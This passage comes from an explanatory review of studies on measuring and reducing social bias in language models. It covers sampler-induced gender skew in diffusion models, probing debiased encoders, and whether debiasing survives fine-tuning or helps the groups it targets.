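It is uncertain how often reducing one bias makes others worse. The religion part of Chand and colleagues' test has only 78 items, so each score has a standard error of nearly 6 points. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reviews similar experiments on other machine-learning systems. In one of them, improving fairness for a single attribute reduced it for others in 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3% in some settings. That average is not much above the 50% expected if the other attributes changed at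 random. Another study in the review found that the side effects depended mainly on how strongly the attributes were correlated.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether debiasing survives later training on other topics. After treating the four encoders for gender, race and religion, they applied RobustDebias again with sentences about body type, age and ability. BERT's StereoSet score rose from 52.3 to 56.5, so it lost more than half of its advantage over ordinary training. RoBERTa and DistilBERT barely changed, and ALBERT improved from 55.9 to 54.3. They didn't report bias scores for the added topics, even though CrowS-Pairs covers age, disability and physical appearance.

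A method may increase a new kind of bias even when researchers aim it directly at that bias. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that suppressing internal model features chosen in one way reduced gender and race bias by 6% to 34% but increased education bias by 75.5%. Choosing the features in a different way reduced education bias by 30.7%. Success on gender, which most encoder papers test first and often exclusively, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for other groups.

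### Models that write by filling blanks

Masked diffusion language models generate whole texts by starting from a row of blanks and filling in a few at a time. At each step, the model gives probabilities for every remaining blank, and a separate procedure, the sampler, decides which blanks to fill and with what. One can measure and reduce bias in these probabilities as in BERT, but the sampler can also introduce bias.

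Che, Haque and colleagues (*Who Gets Unmasked?*, October 2026) asked LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, for a short story about a manager. Before filling any blanks, the model put 66% of its probability on a female protagonist, but only 21% of the finished stories had one.

#### How the sampler changes the odds

LLaDA's default sampler draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities, and discards the rest to draw again at the next step. Suppose the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40% at some blank. If the sampler draws "she", that word competes with the words at other blanks with a probability of only 0.4, so the sampler is more likely to discard it and draw again. If $a_{\text{he}}$ and $a_{\text{she}}$ are the chances of keeping each word once drawn, and nothing else changes between steps, then

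$$\frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{a_{\text{he}}}{a_{\text{she}}}$$

Che and colleagues estimate that LLaDA's sampler multiplies the odds by about 2.3. That raises odds of 1.5 against "she" to 3.45, so the chance of "she" falls from 40% to 22%.

This favours whichever word is more probable, so by itself it would have raised the share of female managers from 66% to about 82%. The reversal also depends on the order in which the sampler fills the blanks. By default, it starts where the model is most confident, and the words it writes there tend to make a male protagonist more likely. By the time it reaches the first pronoun, "he" can be the more probable word, and favouring probable words then makes "she" even less likely to be chosen.

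Che and colleagues tested the effect of the order in which blanks are filled, using prompts for which the model's initial probabilities were close to even. They stopped each story just before its first gendered word and filled the remaining blanks in random order. The protagonist was male in 69% of the stories whose earlier blanks had been filled in order of confidence, and in 49% of those whose earlier blanks had been filled in random order. Filling more blanks per step, which makes the model faster, increased the shift toward male protagonists. With the default sampler, the male share on such prompts rose from 55% at one word per step to 80% at four.

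#### Deciding the pronoun first

The proposed fix, Fork-First Sampling, settles the protagonist's gender before the model writes anything else:

1. Run the model once on the blank text and find where a pronoun for the protagonist is most likely to go.
2. Draw the gender at random, using either the model's own probabilities or a target such as 50% each.
3. Write the matching pronoun in that place.
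4. Let the usual sampler fill in the rest.

The extra run adds about 2% to the computation. With a target of 50%, the share of female protagonists was within 0.6 percentage points in LLaDA and 1.4 in Dream, another diffusion model. At least 98% of the stories kept the chosen gender throughout, and they were more fluent than the default sampler's. Specifying the gender in the prompt also met the target, but about 3% of those stories included a remark that the protagonist's gender was unusual, compared with under 0.5% normally.

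Using the model's own probabilities in step 2 preserves any stereotypes they contain. Across 60 occupations, LLaDA's initial probabilities correlated at 0.80 with the actual shares of women in US jobs. An equalising loss could change those probabilities, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the sampler. On prompts where LLaDA's probabilities were already close to even, the share of female protagonists under the default sampler was still about 14 percentage points below parity.

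## Whether a debiased encoder treats groups more equally in use

In LLaDA, a sampler comes between the model's probabilities and the finished story. In most systems built on an encoder, a classifier that a developer has trained on labelled examples comes between the encoder and the user. Debiasing the encoder improves such a system only if all of these claims hold:

1. The pretrained encoder associates groups with stereotyped attributes.
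2. Debiasing removes these associations.
3. They don't come back when a developer fine-tunes the encoder for a task.
4. They help to cause the classifier's unequal treatment of the groups.
5. More equal treatment leaves the worse-off group better off.

Bias scores support the first claim. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) points out that debiasing a model's vectors helps only if they affect its behaviour in the task. It found that changing the gender information in the input vectors of an LSTM, an older kind of language model, changed the model's bias in later use.

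### Removed or hidden

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined debiased pre-BERT word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. One debiasing method removes the gender direction from the vector of every gender-neutral word, so that "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

They picked the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards one gender before debiasing, 500 for each gender, and had a clustering program sort their vectors into two sets without gender labels. The sets matched the words' original leanings 99.9% of the time before debiasing and still 92.5% afterwards. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original leaning from the vector. On 4,000 other words, it was right 98.3% of the time before debiasing and 88.9% afterwards. After a second debiasing method, which gathers the gender information into one coordinate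 that users can drop, it was right 96.5% of the time.

A small calculation shows why so much remains. Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a component of 0.3 each along the gender direction. Without that direction, their similarity is

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.3 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.3^2} = \frac{0.51}{0.91} \approx 0.56$$

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer linked to "she" but is still almost as close to "receptionist" as it was before. A program that learns from past hiring decisions to mark down either job title will tend to mark down the other too, without any reference to gender.

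Some of what remains is not bias. The most female-leaning words included "breastfeeding" and the most male-leaning ones included "rookie" and "training camp", and useful vectors should separate words about babies from words about sport. Choosing the most extreme words also makes the two sets easier to tell apart. Still, the experiment shows that a score based on similarity to "he" and "she" can miss most of the information a classifier could use.

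#### Probing an encoder

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier is a probe. A probe's accuracy can mislead, because the probe may memorise its training examples instead of reading information that is easy to find. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, therefore trained their probe on growing portions of the data and measured how well it predicted the examples it had not yet seen. For $n$ people, half of them women, their measure is

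$$\text{compression} = \frac{n}{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(z_i)}$$

where $p(z_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to person $i$'s actual gender. Guessing costs one bit per person and gives a compression of 1. A compression of 4 means that the vectors cut the cost to a quarter of a bit.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from online biographies, using either the original training data or one of three altered versions. Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words. Subsampling drops biographies until each occupation has as many women as men, and oversampling repeats some biographies to reach the same balance.

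The true positive rate for an occupation is the share of its members whom the classifier recognises. Orgad and colleagues calculated the gap between women's and men's rates in each occupation, and correlated the gaps with the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means that the classifier does relatively better on women where women are common. Finally, they froze each encoder and trained a new output layer on the original data:

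| Training data | Compression | Correlation | Correlation with new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The new output layer undid most of the improvement from subsampling, which had looked like the best treatment by far. The encoder still contained gender information, and the new layer used it. Orgad and colleagues also got a correlation of 0.15 by training only an output layer on subsampled data, on top of an unchanged RoBERTa. A classifier can therefore look fairer even though its encoder has not changed.

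The researchers take the scrubbed model's stability as a sign that its encoder changed. The model's low compression supports this, but the model also had little improvement to lose. The subsampled model did keep one gain. Its score on a measure of whether predictions are equally reliable for women and men was 1.22 before the new layer and 1.32 after it, compared with 9.70 for the model trained on the original data.

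In coreference, more of the change was in the encoder. Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data cut the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3, and with a new output layer the gap rose only to 3.7. Across the coreference models, compression explained 82% of the variation in this gap, while a test related to SEAT explained 25%. Probing is therefore a better way than SEAT to check whether debiasing has changed the encoder. Guo and colleagues did not probe the models they treated with Auto-Debias.

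### A bias score that falls while the gap stays

Suppose an encoder gives "surgeon" a probability of 3% after "he is a" and 1% after "she is a". Debiasing brings both to 2%, so the log ratio falls from 1.10 to zero. A developer then fine-tunes the encoder to recognise surgeons from biographies without pronouns. Some surgeons write about trauma, and the rest write about a children's hospital. Most people in the training data who mention a children's hospital are nurses or paediatricians, so the classifier recognises 90% of the surgeons who write about trauma and only 50% of the others. If 80% of the male surgeons and 30% of the female ones write about trauma, the true positive rates are

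$$\text{men: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82, \qquad \text{women: } 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62$$

The classifier misses 18% of the men and 38% of the women. The calculation of this gap doesn't use the encoder's completions for "he" and "she", so making those completions equal doesn't change the gap.

These numbers are invented, but Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found the same pattern in RoBERTa. They applied SentDebias to the word vectors at various strengths, then fine-tuned the model on biographies from 28 occupations, using a dataset of more than 400,000 with the pronouns deleted. A bias score based on Kurita and colleagues' fell as intended, but the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

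Even at 50 times the normal strength, the gaps for the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the untreated model. The ratios also hardly changed, so the gaps stayed about the same size. The correlation alone couldn't show this, since it would be perfect even if every gap had halved.

### What survives fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model, so training on the biographies alone is enough to produce nearly the same pattern. Their regression also supports this conclusion. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's, while lowering the bias score by as much as debiasing did for nurses went with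 a change of 0.5%.

Pretraining mattered more in their other task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia. They removed from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms. The pretrained model's gaps between the terms stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.93), while those of the model without pretraining changed almost completely (0.09). RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Associations from pretraining can therefore affect a classifier, at least when the fine-tuning data don't mention the group.

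Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested seven encoders, each in its original form and after debiasing with Context-Debias, CDA or dropout. All three methods lowered the bias scores. After fine-tuning, however, the debiased models tended to show more gender bias than the originals in occupation prediction and textual entailment. They showed less only when rating how similar two sentences are. That task had 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 and 392,700 for the others, so fine-tuning changed the encoder less. Kaneko and colleagues also compared three bias scores with three measures of task bias across all 28 models. After fine-tuning, the nine rank correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.38, and only one was statistically significant.

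They conclude that encoders relearn bias from both the texts and the labels. A sentence pair such as "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" is harmless unless somebody labels the second as following from the first. They show that task bias rose over 5,500 steps of fine-tuning, but this is weaker evidence of relearning than it looks. A classifier that has barely started training does badly on every group, so the gap between groups can start near zero whatever the encoder contains. The comparison with the original encoders is better evidence.

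Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), of the bank Wells Fargo, also found in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* that changes made before fine-tuning had little effect.

#### The case for survival

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) used a different design and reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They debiased RoBERTa while training it on one labelled task, discarded the output layer, and fine-tuned the encoder on new data without further debiasing. For hate speech, they debiased the model by penalising any change in its prediction when they deleted a group word such as "muslim" from the sentence.

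The table compares this with three alternatives. Each hate speech figure is the sum, over 25 group words, of the absolute difference between the false alarm rate for that word and the overall rate. The coreference figure is the gap in performance between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

| New data (earlier data) | No earlier task | Earlier task, no debiasing | Earlier task, debiased | Debiased on the new data |
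|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab (other Gab posts) | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Hate speech on Gab (Stormfront) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront (Gab) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Coreference (occupations) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

When both rounds of training used posts from the same site, the effect of debiasing clearly lasted through the second round, as the drop from 17.7 to 10.0 is several times the margins that Jin and colleagues report. When the rounds used different sites, most of the improvement came from the earlier task itself, and the further drops with debiasing, from 14.0 to 12.2 and from 8.3 to 6.9, are within the margins. For coreference, the debiased encoder did worse than one with no earlier task. Debiasing on the new data worked best wherever the table has a figure for it.

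A test on African American English gave firmer support for transfer between datasets. A classifier debiased on one collection of tweets and fine-tuned on another correctly passed 81.2% of tweets in that dialect, compared with 79.0% without debiasing.

#### Why the results differ

Jin and colleagues used six datasets covering three kinds of bias, although Kaneko and colleagues object that they used only two, both about gender stereotypes. The difference in what the researchers debiased better explains the studies' different results. Jin and colleagues penalised the model for relying on group words to decide whether a post is hateful, which causes false alarms, and their new task usually called for the same decision. Steed and colleagues and Kaneko and colleagues changed general associations and then trained the model on tasks that could teach it new ones. Steed and colleagues see little conflict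 between their findings and those of Jin and colleagues, since both studies found that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

The results also depend on which gender cues remain in the data. Balancing the number of men and women in each occupation had a large effect for Orgad and colleagues, whose dataset of biographies still contained names and pronouns, because it broke an obvious link between "she" and "nurse". It had almost no effect for Steed and colleagues, who had already deleted the pronouns. That left subtler cues, such as the kind of work a surgeon describes, which balancing the numbers doesn't change.

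An encoder also needs different changes to do well on each measure. In the hate speech test, a single word causes the error, and making the model less sensitive to that word fixes it. In the biographies, the error comes from many words that don't indicate gender on their own.

### When a smaller gap leaves people worse off

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group gains or because the other group loses. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, set two conditions for acceptable debiasing in an occupation. The true positive rate of the group that started with the lower rate must not fall, and the gap must shrink. A stricter version requires that neither group's rate falls.

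They applied four methods to the task of predicting occupations from biographies. These are some results, in percent, for equality of opportunity, a method that pushes a classifier towards equal true positive rates:

| Occupation | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 62 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 26 | 3 |
| Nurse | 70 | 70 | 81 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
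| Psychologist | 62 | 74 | 65 | 48 | 3 | 25 |

For surgeons, the gap almost disappeared because the classifier stopped recognising a third of the men it had recognised before, while the recognition rate for women rose by less than one point. If a hospital used this classifier to decide who sees a job advertisement, about 60% of the surgeons of each gender would now miss it. The result meets the two basic conditions and fails only the stricter version. For psychologists, the method created a large gap where there had been almost none.

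That method works on the classifier, while the evidence on encoders comes from INLP, which Zhu and colleagues applied to BERT's vectors. INLP lowered the typical gap from 15.7 points to 12.1, but the true positive rate fell from 80.6% to 78.9% for women and from 78.7% to 76.8% for men. The gap grew in 14% of occupations, compared with 39% for each of the other methods. Results for individual occupations varied by up to 14 points between runs, so it is hard to tell which groups INLP helped.

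None of the four methods met the basic conditions in more than half of the occupations. The method that came closest trains a separate classifier for each gender, and it lowered the typical gap only from 15.65 to 15.61. A method that changes almost nothing is unlikely to harm anyone, so Zhu and colleagues treat their conditions as a minimum requirement rather than a measure of success.

Developers can easily overlook this kind of damage. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) looks separately at test examples with female, male and stereotypical words, and finds that ordinary benchmark results understate the effect of debiasing on every task examined. If 5% of a benchmark's examples mention women and accuracy falls by 10 points on those alone, the overall result falls by only half a point. Debiasing can therefore harm the people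 it should protect even when GLUE results are reported as unchanged.

### Newer evidence from models that write text

Two studies from 2025 revisit whether bias carries over from a pretrained model, but neither tests encoders. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier results led people to assume that bias in a pretrained model hardly matters. They studied versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral adapted by prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. The models had to decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They did this both when the model continued the text and when it answered a multiple-choice question.

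Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In tests on other groups, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. Using one measure for both settings removes a weakness of the encoder studies, where a low correlation might only mean that two tests measure different things. But a high correlation is to be expected when the weights and sentences are the same. It also doesn't show that the amount of bias stayed the same, and the largest Llama's average bias fell from 22% to 10% when it answered questions. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should make pretrained models fairer, though they did not debias one and measure the effect.

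Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment on Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. Their method uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Training lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, raises that of the other, and penalises the squared difference between them. A fourth term keeps the model's predictions on neutral prompts close to the original ones. The penalty on the difference was needed to prevent extreme over-correction. Without it, the stereotyped answer's share of the probability in Gemma fell from 81% to zero. With it, the share fell to 45%.

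The researchers then used the models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk, and compared the results for men and women on three measures of fairness. Fairness improved in 24 of the 27 comparisons when they froze the language model and put a simple classifier on top, and in 23 when they fine-tuned the language model itself. Most of the gains were small. In Llama, the difference between the two answers shrank by 89%, while the gap in error rates on the income task shrank by only 7%, from 0.300 to 0.280. On the smallest dataset, German Credit, the fine-tuned Llama's gap in error rates nearly doubled, from 0.130 to 0.240.

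This is the most direct evidence that reducing a model's stereotypes before fine-tuning it for a task can make its decisions somewhat fairer, but the result may not carry over to BERT, because Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the debiased ones untouched. Developers usually fine-tune all of an encoder's weights, which gives the task data more opportunity to undo the debiasing. Freezing the encoder would keep the debiased weights intact, but it didn't reliably reduce bias when Jin and colleagues tried it. They froze their debiased RoBERTa and trained only a new output layer, and bias fell in one of three tests and rose in the other two. The classifier also got worse at its task in all three.
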